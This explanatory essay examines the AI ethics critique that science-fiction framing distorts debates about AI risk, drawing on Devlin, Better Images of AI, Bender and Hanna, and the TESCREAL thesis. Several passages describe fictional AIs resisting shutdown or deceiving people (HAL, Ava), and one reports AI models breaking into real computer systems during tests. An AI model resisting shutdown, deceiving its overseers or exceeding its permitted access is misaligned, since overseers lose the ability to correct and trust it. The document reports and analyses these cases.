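# The AI ethics critique of science fiction framing in debates about AI risk

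## What the critics object to and how the dispute arose

"Science fiction framing" means presenting real artificial intelligence (AI) through the characters, plots or pictures of science fiction. Some scholars who study the social effects of AI argue that this framing distorts how people judge the technology's risks. In their view, people who picture AI as a rebellious robot come to fear a machine that does not exist and pay too little attention to the companies whose products already do harm.

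### The stock of stories

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. It derives from *robota*, Czech for forced labour, and Čapek's robots are workers made of flesh and mass-produced in a factory. The linguist Emily M. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article on the history of the term, describes them as artificial biological entities. In the play, they rise up and kill almost every human on Earth. Later writers made their robots of metal but kept the plot, in which people build servants who turn on them.

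Isaac Asimov disliked that plot and wrote robots with safeguards. His 1942 story "Runaround" set out the Three Laws of Robotics: a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. The public took from this the idea that engineers can make a machine safe by giving it a short, ranked list of commands. In Asimov's own stories, however, the laws do not always work. The robot in "Runaround" receives a casually worded order that would take it into danger, and it runs in circles because its duties to obey and to protect itself cancel out.

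HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). It has no body apart from the ship, only a red camera lens and a mild, polite voice. When the astronauts plan to disconnect it, it starts killing them. Audiences learned from HAL to assume that a machine that speaks fluently has a mind, with motives it can hide and a wish to stay switched on.

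In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network becomes self-aware, judges humanity a threat and starts a nuclear war. Its agent is a humanoid killer with a metal skeleton under living skin. The film spread the idea that a machine turns hostile as soon as it becomes self-aware, and gave picture editors an image to illustrate it. That image irritates some people who warn about AI catastrophe, as well as the critics. Emilia Javorsky, who directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats such as nuclear weapons and advanced AI, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

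*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) lists friendly fictional machines, namely Data from *Star Trek*, C-3PO from *Star Wars* and Samantha from *Her*, alongside HAL and the Terminator. The stories assume that each machine, kind or murderous, is someone with feelings and purposes. That assumption arguably matters more to the critique than the violence does, because it applies equally to a chatbot that a company sells as a companion.

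### Two research communities and their vocabulary

AI ethics scholars focus on harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, and on who is accountable for them. AI safety researchers focus on preventing severe harm from very capable AI, including loss of human control over it. Many of them worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

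They usually connect that risk with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Part of the dispute is over what counts as AGI. Rehak's definition includes motivation, consciousness and emotions, which makes an AGI much like a film character. Rehak suspects that people go on discussing AGI partly for business reasons and partly because such beings are so central to science fiction. AI safety researchers generally require only that the system can do the tasks, whether or not it feels anything. Someone who uses the more demanding definition will think a warning about AGI refers to a machine like HAL, even when the speaker means a program that very competently pursues a badly chosen goal.

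Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) give the fullest account of the dispute in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describing the stereotype of each community before disputing it. They trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias and fairness, to critical theory and to the social study of science. AI safety has older roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, but its current members come largely from a community that formed around existential risk. Many in that community support effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, or longtermism, the view that people should give the far future heavy weight when deciding what to do today.

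Bristow and colleagues find a disagreement about probability beneath the cultural differences. AI safety researchers think that if developers carry on, they will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. AI ethics scholars put the chance of this in the foreseeable future at negligible or nil. These estimates affect, among other things, how much money each side would spend on the problem and how readily it credits the other with good faith. The two sides also differ in their values. AI safety researchers lean utilitarian and include future generations among the people they want to protect, while AI ethics scholars give priority to those who already carry most of the burden.

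AI ethics scholars object to using the word "safety" to mean only preventing extinction, since an arrest based on a faulty face match is a safety problem too. Bristow and colleagues observe that calling such harms "near-term" is misleading, because discrimination is likely to persist for a long time. They also stress that stereotypes hide how much the two communities agree. Both distrust the companies' commitment to responsible development, and both support many of the same rules.

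### The clash of 2023

These tensions were several years old when newspapers began covering them. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called for all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The signers asked whether humanity should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether it should "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Much of what they proposed was ordinary regulation, such as outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and new public authorities to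 oversee developers.

The letter cited a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, to support its statement that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". The paper was written by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had earlier overseen ethical AI research at Google. "Stochastic parrot" is their term for a language model, which they describe as a program that strings words together by statistical pattern without understanding them. That description fits poorly with the letter's warning about nonhuman minds, as they quickly pointed out.

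Their joint reply came on 31 March. They agreed with several of the recommendations and had proposed some of them first, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their objection that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", which steered the debate towards imagined "powerful digital minds". In a longer passage, which Axbom (2023) reproduced the same day, the four criticise the institute itself, calling it a longtermist organisation and tying it to a vision of the future in which enhanced "posthumans" settle space and create trillions of digital people. The charge of science fiction was therefore aimed from the beginning at both the signers' picture of AI and the worldview of the people who organised them.

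The summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), instead attributes the harms of "so-called AI" to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". This wording identifies the company as the actor, so a regulator knows whom to question. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell made the more practical complaint that nobody could tell what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. She added that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". The same report noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

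On 8 May, 16 women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, made a similar complaint in a letter released by Free Press. They criticised news media for relying on wealthy white men to explain the dangers of AI, according to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023). They wrote that officials and companies consulting on new technology sidelined them because they discussed "real and present danger and not science fiction".

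Three weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice worries about the most severe risks, and to let experts who held them see how many others did too. It had an impact, and aroused suspicion, because of who signed it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed companies that were building the technology. Supporters took the executives' signatures as an admission against interest, but to the critics they looked like advertising.

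Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, answered that August with an opinion article in Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They contrasted wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care with "the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". In the Deccan Herald's reprint, they warn the public and regulators not to fall for a "science-fiction maneuver". The version now on Scientific American's site has only "maneuver".

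In 2023, AI ethics critics and people warning of extinction shared some concerns, and they disagreed more sharply about framing than about policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harms people already feel, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks alongside the threat to human existence. Gebru and several Google DeepMind researchers signed a joint statement against AI harms that same year. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared the statement and cited a working group which held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

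By autumn 2026 the dispute was mainstream news. In September a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee said on Anderson Cooper's television programme that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus (2026) objected in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Within days, Lennard (2026) criticised tech executives in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and Richard Seymour did the same in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

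### Four claims that need separate evidence

Critics often deliver the critique as one argument. It contains at least four, and someone could accept any of them while rejecting the rest.

The misinformation claim is that fiction gives the public false beliefs about what AI is. Kate Devlin, who writes on robot myths, makes this claim, as does Better Images of AI, a project that offers replacements for stock pictures of glowing brains and white androids. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) summarises an interview in which Bender agrees, saying that current tools share little with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. Surveys can show what people believe, but only an experiment, or something close to one, can show that films and pictures caused those beliefs. The claim also depends on a correct account of what AI can do at the time, so a belief that was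 plainly false in 2015 may need checking again.

The marketing claim is that companies exploit the public's familiarity with fiction to sell AI. Bender argues that technologists who speak earnestly of thinking machines "leverage their audiences' familiarity with the speculative worlds of science fiction", and she calls "artificial intelligence" itself a marketing term, coined for a grant proposal in 1955. Gebru told Democracy Now!, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that executives market faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while they lobby to regulate themselves. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) presents a version of the claim in which frightening stories also promote AI, because a company that makes its product sound dangerous gets advertising it could not buy. Evidence for the marketing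 claim would come from what companies tell customers, investors and legislators, and from whether it works on them, but proof that a warning is profitable would not settle whether it is true.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are the main proponents of the motivation claim, that fiction and related ideologies drive the people who build AI. Torres told Popular Science in 2023 that longtermists had promoted AGI as a "messianic thing that's going to save humanity", and that billionaires believed this and companies began to build it. Torres said the same people then became frightened by how fast it was progressing. In September 2025, Bender and Hanna released a podcast episode on how science fiction influenced AI's promoters. Assessing the motivation claim requires historical evidence about what founders read and wrote, who paid for the first laboratories, and whether those people would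 have acted differently without the ideas.

The marketing and motivation claims conflict more than the critics tend to admit, because someone who invents a danger to sell a product doesn't believe in it. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, describe a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes they are building a machine god", and in the same paragraph call the resulting story "the narrative of Big Tech". Both claims can be right if engineers believe the story and publicists exploit it, or if one executive does some of each. But evidence that a person is sincere then counts against the cynical reading of their warnings, so a critic has to say which reading applies to whom.

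The distraction claim is that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention or resources away from the harms AI does now. Hanna and Bender made it in response to the extinction statement, Lennard repeats it, and Bender made it again to the BBC in May 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she said the companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploited workers. Of the four claims, this is the easiest to measure, since researchers can count news stories, grants and bills, and can test whether people who read about extinction become less concerned about bias. But the results are easy to misinterpret, because a rise in coverage of one danger shows displacement only if coverage of the other would otherwise have been higher. Some AI safety researchers, as Bristow and colleagues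 note, also dispute that the imbalance in resources exists.

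## The argument that robot myths and stock pictures mislead the public

Kate Devlin examined the misinformation claim through the sex robot, which newspapers wrote about for years before anyone could buy one. Devlin is a professor of artificial intelligence and society who studied archaeology before taking a doctorate in computer science, according to King's College London's *Professor Kate Devlin*. *Turned On* (Devlin, 2018) draws on both subjects. It follows the idea of the artificial lover from ancient Greece to recent film, then compares it with the machines that inventors had actually built.

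### Artificial lovers in story and in the workshop

Fantasy Literature's review, *Turned On*, retells two of the book's ancient examples. Laodamia commissioned a bronze likeness of her dead husband and took it to bed, and Nabis, a king of Sparta, had a lifelike robot dressed as his dead wife. People evidently wanted such companions long before they could make them. Devlin told Matharu, in *There’s a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel*, that centuries of these stories have "primed" people to want an artificial partner, and that science fiction films keep reinforcing that wish.

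Film also gave female robots few roles. In Plutopia News Network's *Kate Devlin*, Devlin, who wrote about such "fembots" with Olivia Belton in 2020, says they tend either to be very subservient or to break their programming and go rogue. She takes the second plot as a cautionary tale about feminism getting out of control. On that reading, the rebellion reflects men's fear of women and has little to do with machines. *Gender imaginaries in sci-fi and real-life AI* (2026) similarly treats *The Stepford Wives*, a 1975 film about obedient robot wives, as a story about confining women to domestic service.

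The tabloids had reported that sex robots would take over the world and replace women, but the machines themselves were a disappointment. When Wilton, in *Beyond sex robots*, asked Devlin in 2017 which myths about sex robots needed debunking, she answered, "That they exist." At the factory of the American company that makes RealDolls, Devlin met Harmony, a sex doll with a motorised head that could smile, blink and talk. Devlin (2018) reported that it did not move from the neck down, and she later told New Humanist that someone had to prop it up. In 2018 she called Harmony the first commercially available model, yet during the Covid lockdown she said that none was really on sale. The number of existing sex robots depended on how much a doll had to do to count as one.

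Devlin thinks designers were wrong to copy the human body. A convincing imitation is very hard to build, and a nearly convincing one repels people, an effect roboticists call the uncanny valley. The prototypes also inherited their shape from sex dolls made by men for men, which Devlin describes as a cartoonish stereotype of a woman. In a passage that VICE quotes, she writes, "We could engineer whatever we wanted", and asks why designers should try, and fail, to make something realistic. At two events she ran in 2016 and 2017, teams built soft tentacles that curl around the body, a blanket with sensors, and inflatable tubes that hug the wearer. She expects such forms to also calm some of the fear, since people are unlikely to see a blanket as a rival.

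Her comparison shows that the headlines were wrong about the hardware, but it shows less about what the public believed. Some of her findings also complicate the idea that humanlike machines deceive people. Doll owners gave their dolls names and life stories, but she told New Humanist that people who grow attached to technology are "very clear all along that it is a piece of technology". Someone can respond warmly to a machine without believing anything false about it, and a survey of beliefs would miss that response.

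Artificial companions did arrive soon afterwards, but without bodies. Large language models have led millions of people to form deep attachments to chatbots, according to the summary of *The Illusion of Neutral Technology*, a November 2026 openDemocracy podcast episode with Devlin. She had foreseen part of this, since Harmony's software also ran as a phone app, which she called "the perfect pocket girlfriend". But a reader who had concluded from the propped-up doll that artificial companionship was a long way off would have been wrong within a few years.

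Devlin has said little about catastrophic risk. In 2017 she told Wilton that AI's current threat was biased data and a lack of diversity, and "not superintelligence and a robot takeover". In the lockdown interview she called robot revolt "one of the further away threats". The 2026 podcast summary likewise ranks the environmental harm from data centres and exploited labour ahead of superintelligent robots. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) uses "doom" to mean the feeling that nobody can resist the spread of AI, and does not discuss extinction. The recent publication closest to the subject on her curriculum vitae (Devlin 2026) is a paper in which she and Oriane Peter argue for more participation in deciding how language models should behave.

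Her work therefore bears on the dispute about existential risk only indirectly. It helps explain why a rebellious robot is so easy to imagine, but she does not assess whether developers could lose control of software that has no body. She touched on the question once, in 2015, in Goldsmiths' *In defence of sex machines*, which opposed a campaign to ban sex robots. She wrote that machines are what we make them, at least for now, and that if people had lost that control they would have "a whole other set of problems".

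### Better Images of AI

The project Better Images of AI argues that stock images, the generic pictures that editors take from databases to illustrate a topic, misinform the public about AI. The project opened a free online library of alternatives in December 2021. We and AI manages it, and the BBC's research department contributed images and web development. In 2022 the team held four roundtables with people who use pictures of AI and four workshops on how to make better ones. Dihal and Duarte (2023) turned these conversations with over 100 experts into a guide, *Better Images of AI*, which lists eight elements that journalists, press officers, teachers and activists should avoid in such pictures.

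| Element | Dihal and Duarte's objection |
|---|---|
| Descending code | It refers to the *Matrix* films, in which AI enslaves people; viewers who miss the reference see a wall of meaningless symbols |
| White robots | They associate intelligence with being white |
| The colour blue | It can seem male, clinical and distant, and nudges people towards resignation |
| Science fiction references | Old films have shaped expectations of AI more than any single real technology has |
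| Variations on *The Creation of Adam* | Michelangelo's touching hands make AI look godlike and its developers divine |
| The human brain | It suggests that machines can do, or soon will do, whatever a brain can |
| White men in suits | They leave out developers, data labellers and the miners of rare earths |
| Anthropomorphism | A humanlike figure seems to act of its own free will, which hides its makers |

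The guide also sets out four principles. Honesty means showing only what the technology can do. Humanity means showing people who make or use AI, and never showing AI as a person. Necessity means considering whether the picture has to show AI at all, since a publication about AI in agriculture can use pictures of farming. Specificity means showing the particular technology or effect under discussion, so an article about image recognition should not be illustrated with an android.

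Dihal and Duarte use drawings of medical AI as a humanoid robot with a stethoscope to show what an honest picture should avoid. They object that no such machine exists and that nobody is likely to build one. The drawing gives a body to what is usually software, such as a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and puts it in the doctor's place. A patient who sees it may wonder whether to trust the robot, when it would be more useful to ask who tested the program, on which patients, and whether a doctor checks the results. A picture that followed the guide might show a radiologist looking at a marked scan on a screen, which would include at least one of the people responsible.

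AI ethics scholars care most about responsibility here. When a picture shows only a robot, the viewer has nobody else to credit or blame for what it does. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors objected to the wording of the 2023 pause letter for much the same reason. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, describes the belief that AI systems came to be as they are without human intervention as "sociotechnical blindness", a term she takes from Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio. One of her examples is Sophia, a humanoid robot that Hanson Robotics built. Saudi Arabia made it a citizen in 2017, and Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, met it for a conversation event the next year, although its actions were limited and scripted. Whoever wrote the script was responsible for what Sophia said.

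The guide's entry on white robots is based on *The Whiteness of AI*, a 2020 paper by Dihal and the philosopher Stephen Cave. They observe that robot makers, film-makers and picture agencies mostly portray AI as white, in colour, ethnicity or both, and they suggest several reasons. The people who create these images are mostly white. Western culture has also long associated intelligence, professionalism and power with white people, so machines with those qualities are imagined as white. White robot servants also let white audiences imagine a life of leisure from which people of colour have been removed. Counting pictures could confirm that most portray AI as white, but it could hardly show which of these explanations is right. The guide also raises the concern that such pictures hinder racial diversity among the people who develop AI and make decisions about it.

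### Testing the case against the pictures

Evidence from roundtables and workshops that professionals dislike the stock pictures doesn't establish how the pictures affect readers. Dihal and Duarte write that misleading images hinder understanding and create fears of technologies that do not exist, and they cite research in which non-experts confused AI with robotics. Those people may have got the idea from a film or a toy rather than from stock pictures. Editors may also choose androids because readers already recognise them, in which case the confusion is partly why the pictures are used.

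An experimenter could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to read the same article with a picture of an android, a photograph of a data centre or no picture, then asking them what AI can do and who is responsible for its mistakes. The guide contains no such experiment. Several would be needed because the predicted effects differ. The colour blue is expected to make readers feel resigned, an armed android to frighten them, and a glowing brain to make them overestimate the machine.

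Some of the experts also had a commercial interest. The chief executive of one AI company told a roundtable that AI is "always scary" in pictures and that this distances the company from the people it wants to reach. Calmer pictures would benefit the company whether or not its product warranted them.

There is even less evidence on newsrooms. In June 2023 an AFP report in Digital Journal called the Terminator "a seductive image, particularly for the media". Devlin, in *39. Media vs. the machine*, wrote in 2025 as though that habit had faded. She recalled that AI stories used to be about doom and carry a Terminator picture, whereas the press now alternates between promises of riches and embarrassing mistakes, such as a government map that confused rock with bog. This is one well-informed reader's impression. Dihal and Duarte report more demand for images and advice than they have the money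 to meet, so some people do want alternatives, but only a comparison of pictures published before and after 2021 could show how far editors have changed.

Even with better data, the honesty principle would be hard to apply to stories about future AI risk, because it tells illustrators not to extrapolate "into an unlikely future". A newspaper can illustrate a warning about rising seas with a map of the streets that would flood, and readers accept it if the caption explains the projection. A strict reading of the guide rules out an equivalent for AI, while a looser reading allows one if the future it shows is likely, which is what AI ethics scholars and AI safety researchers disagree about. Both readings favour people who expect AI to stay roughly as it is.

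Such stories work better with pictures that are necessary and specific. An editor could illustrate a warning about automated cyberattacks with a picture of the hospital or power station at risk. Dihal and Duarte point out that androids with guns give a false idea of what autonomous weapons look like, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots agrees. According to the AFP report, the group considers the Terminator scenario unlikely in the coming decades, if ever, but still sees an existential risk in letting machines decide who lives and dies.

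Parts of the guide have also dated. It says a brain is the wrong image because AI technologies are "highly specialised". That was already a strained description of chatbots in early 2023, and it is wrong in late 2026, when a single model can write software, prove theorems and discuss a medical scan. The guide also objects to pictures of robots working through difficult mathematics on a blackboard. The robot and the blackboard are still fanciful, but AI can now do difficult mathematics.

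The humanity principle can also mislead. A journalism professor at one roundtable described it as "the truth" that "the human is always in the loop". If a company lets its software act with nobody checking, a photograph of an attentive operator would make the company look more careful than it is.

### Fiction as metaphor

Better Images of AI wants to keep science fiction out of pictures of AI. Isabella Hermann would leave the fiction alone and change how people read it. In her account, a film needs characters who want things, so writers give their machines desires, and if the plot requires a robot that could pass for human, an actor plays it. In *Ex Machina* (2015), the robot Ava makes a young programmer fall in love with her, fools him and her inventor, and escapes. The audience has to know that she is a robot and then, like the programmer, forget it. The film-makers designed her looks for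 that purpose, not as a proposal for a product.

Hermann argues that these machines, read as metaphors, are about people. Data in *Star Trek* stands for what it means to be accepted as an equal. Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, expresses how helpless a person feels before a dictatorship or any other power too large to resist. HAL can represent organisations that cannot admit their own flaws and blame "human error" instead. This reading reverses the usual complaint about robot stories, because HAL then shows how institutions avoid responsibility.

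Hermann thinks the harm begins when people mistake the metaphor for a forecast. They look out for humanoid robots and conscious machines, and overlook the governments and companies that use AI to score, nudge, exploit and watch them. She quotes a House of Lords committee that in 2018 called popular portrayals of AI "light-years away" from the more mundane reality. But she argues only that reading stories literally can mislead if those stories influence research, public acceptance and regulation. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further and traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction.

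Neither argument can show that the risk is unreal. Screenwriters may have invented a disaster because it made a good plot, but something similar could still happen for other reasons. Hermann is right that an audience should not conclude that a machine has a will because it has a voice or a face, but AI safety researchers' warning about badly chosen goals does not depend on the machine having a will.

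Her advice not to treat fiction as foresight may also be too sweeping. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) share her impatience with the killer robot but turn to science fiction for help with policy. They interviewed technologists and science fiction writers, held a workshop, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works, looking for themes that matter to the near future of AI. If that approach is sound, the problem is more the reliance on the same few old films than the use of stories to think ahead.

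## The argument that fiction sells AI and drives the people who build it

Kate Devlin and Isabella Hermann ask what audiences take from robot stories, while Emily Bender and Alex Hanna focus more on how salespeople use them. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna define hype as talking up a product until people feel they must buy it, or invest in it, before everyone else does. The field has had such booms before, but Bender and Hanna think the current one is different because its promoters have brought stock science fiction plots into boardrooms and legislatures.

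### From a marketing term to a machine god

The critics first argue that "AI" refers to no coherent set of technologies, and that companies use the term when they will profit from making a product seem humanlike. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, yet nobody sells them as AI. When research money was scarce, firms sold speech synthesis and machine translation without the label. The label returned in the 2010s, after deep learning, a method of finding patterns in very large amounts of data, became practical and investors arrived.

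Bender and Hanna prefer the term "automation" and ask what each product automates. They list five kinds of automation: making decisions, such as setting bail; classifying things, such as faces; recommending films or purchases; transcribing and translating; and generating text and images. People who hear one name for all five tend to credit each product with the abilities of the others. If "AI" can both sharpen photographs and chat about any subject, it may also seem fit to decide who receives welfare payments. Chatbots strengthen this effect most, because it is hard to read fluent language without imagining someone behind it.

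In her encyclopedia article, Bender finds the same move in the 1955 grant proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence". The proposal offered as a "conjecture" the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. That label removed the need to defend the idea, and the rest of the proposal was built on it. The audience's familiarity with fiction makes such a claim easier to accept.

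The book's main example of fiction in government is "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum in late 2023 by asking the guests for their estimates, which ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna object that the notation makes a guess look like a measurement, and that the word "doom" evokes a cartoon battle in which the people in the room are the heroes. They contrast this with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 because software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of a thief. The range of estimates suggests that the guests had no shared method, but it does not show that the low estimates were right.

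Bender and Hanna take the title of Chapter 6 from HAL's refusal to open the doors in *2001*. They divide believers in powerful AI into boosters, who expect it to save humanity, and doomers, who expect it to destroy humanity, and call them "two sides of the same coin". They say both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well if people act wisely. On this view, a doomer's warning makes the product look as powerful as a booster's promise does.

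This describes the heads of AI companies fairly well, since they warn about the technology while building it, but it does not describe everyone who fears AI. People who ask governments to halt the training of larger models, as the signers of the 2023 pause letter did, can hardly think that development is inevitable, and some of them do not expect a happy ending if it continues. The two groups reliably share only the belief that AI could become powerful and act on its own, which is a prediction about technology that may be true.

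The book deals quickly with the awkward fact that many promoters are sincere. Bender and Hanna write that sellers sometimes seem to believe their own marketing, but that it matters more that the marketing sells the product. This is right for a customer, because a hospital that buys a useless program loses its money whatever the seller believed. But a legislator deciding whether to heed a warning has to ask what evidence the speaker has.

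In their newsletter of September 2026, written for readers whose friends and relatives had become frightened, Bender and colleagues reprinted the book's judgement that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or "even nonexistent". The book dates from late 2024. By the time of the newsletter, AI companies had disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests, which is some evidence about control, though far from evidence of extinction. In response, the newsletter recommends Eryk Salvaggio's essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, which rejects the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment" but mainly disputes how the events were described, rather than the events themselves.

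It also complains that policymakers who should know better have fallen for Big Tech's story. Its list of podcast episodes includes one on the "descent into doomerism" of Senator Bernie Sanders, who had hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat. Sanders is an unlikely ally for technology billionaires, so to support this charge, the critics would have to show that the laws such politicians want would help the companies.

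### Whether the systems are purpose-built

Much of this argument depends on Bender's technical claim that the systems for folding proteins, playing chess, translating and producing text are separate, and "all purpose-built" even if they share components. On that view, the label "AI" creates the impression of a single flexible learner.

She separates three things researchers mean by generality. The first is that a system can handle data its developers did not use to build it. The second is that one type of algorithm may suit many tasks, although each trained system performs only one. The third is that a single system might learn as flexibly as a person does. She thinks pursuing this third kind is bad for science, because researchers have accepted very large datasets, or tests that bundle many small tasks, as proof of general ability.

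Her description still fits a chess engine or a face-matching program, but a result in theoretical computer science shows that it does not fit the leading language models of late 2026. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables. Each condition offers three alternatives, and the task is to find out whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. Cleverer methods take fewer, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for decades, held that the time needed must always grow at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero.

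Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. An internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens, or fragments of text, in the process. The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People trained the model, and it drew on decades of human mathematics, but nobody built it specifically to solve 3-SAT.

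One theorem shows depth but is little evidence of breadth. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) provides evidence of breadth by describing how an internal general-purpose model sped up more than 30 open-source biology models roughly fourfold, on average, in just under four weeks. The biology models predict and design molecules, so they are the kind of specialised tools that Bender has in mind. General-purpose systems exist alongside these tools and now do engineering work on them.

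Bender's argument depends on "purpose-built" implying a narrow range of abilities. A defender could reply that language models have a purpose too, since developers first train them to predict text, but the term would then no longer imply that narrow range.

The general models still have serious limits. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. When staff graded the results by hand, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

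After an earlier round of the same project, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models do better on benchmarks than on real work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. Their explanation is close to Bender's complaint about measurement, though they take AI's progress very seriously. The management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He counted a system as AGI if it matches most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and called Fable 5.2 "almost" there, with important gaps.

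Bender and Hanna's practical advice still holds. A theorem about 3-SAT doesn't help a hospital choose software to sort patients, and the hospital should ask what the particular product does and how well. It is also still plausible that films make a sales pitch easier to believe before anyone has checked it. But Bender and Hanna's explanation of why AI seems flexible fails. General models really are flexible, though unevenly, and a company that describes this accurately is not relying on science fiction.

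### The TESCREAL thesis

Bender also objects to the word "intelligence", which she traces to race science and the belief that a single number can capture a person's mental ability. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres apply similar historical criticism to the AGI industry in *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They attribute the fact that so many organisations treat building AGI as a goal that needs no defence to a group of seven ideologies, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL.

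| Ideology | Central idea | Associated figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing | Julian Huxley |
| Extropianism | Humanity should expand and transform itself without limit; an organised, largely libertarian form of transhumanism | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Accelerating technology will soon bring a radical break in history, and people should help it go well | Ray Kurzweil |
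| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; a community that grew up around the website LessWrong | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good they can | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | The far future should weigh heavily in decisions today | Nick Bostrom |

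Gebru and Torres trace the movements behind AGI to eugenics through transhumanism. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving human stock by selective breeding, and governments later used the idea to justify forced sterilisation. Huxley, a biologist who led the British Eugenics Society, popularised the term "transhumanism" in the 1950s for the hope that humanity could transcend itself. From the late 1980s, a new generation of transhumanists put their hopes in genetic engineering and computers, and left the choice to individuals instead of the state. Gebru and Torres argue that the later movements grew out of this transhumanist milieu, shared members and donors with it, and kept its ideal of a superior kind of being. They see AGI as the latest means to that end, and say that wealthy believers funded some of the laboratories pursuing it.

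Grouping the seven is the most disputed step. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) that the grouping erases deep political differences, including those that set apart a long left-wing tradition of hoping technology will liberate people. The people in the table also disagree about AI. Kurzweil looks forward to superhuman machines, while Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international ban on large training runs.

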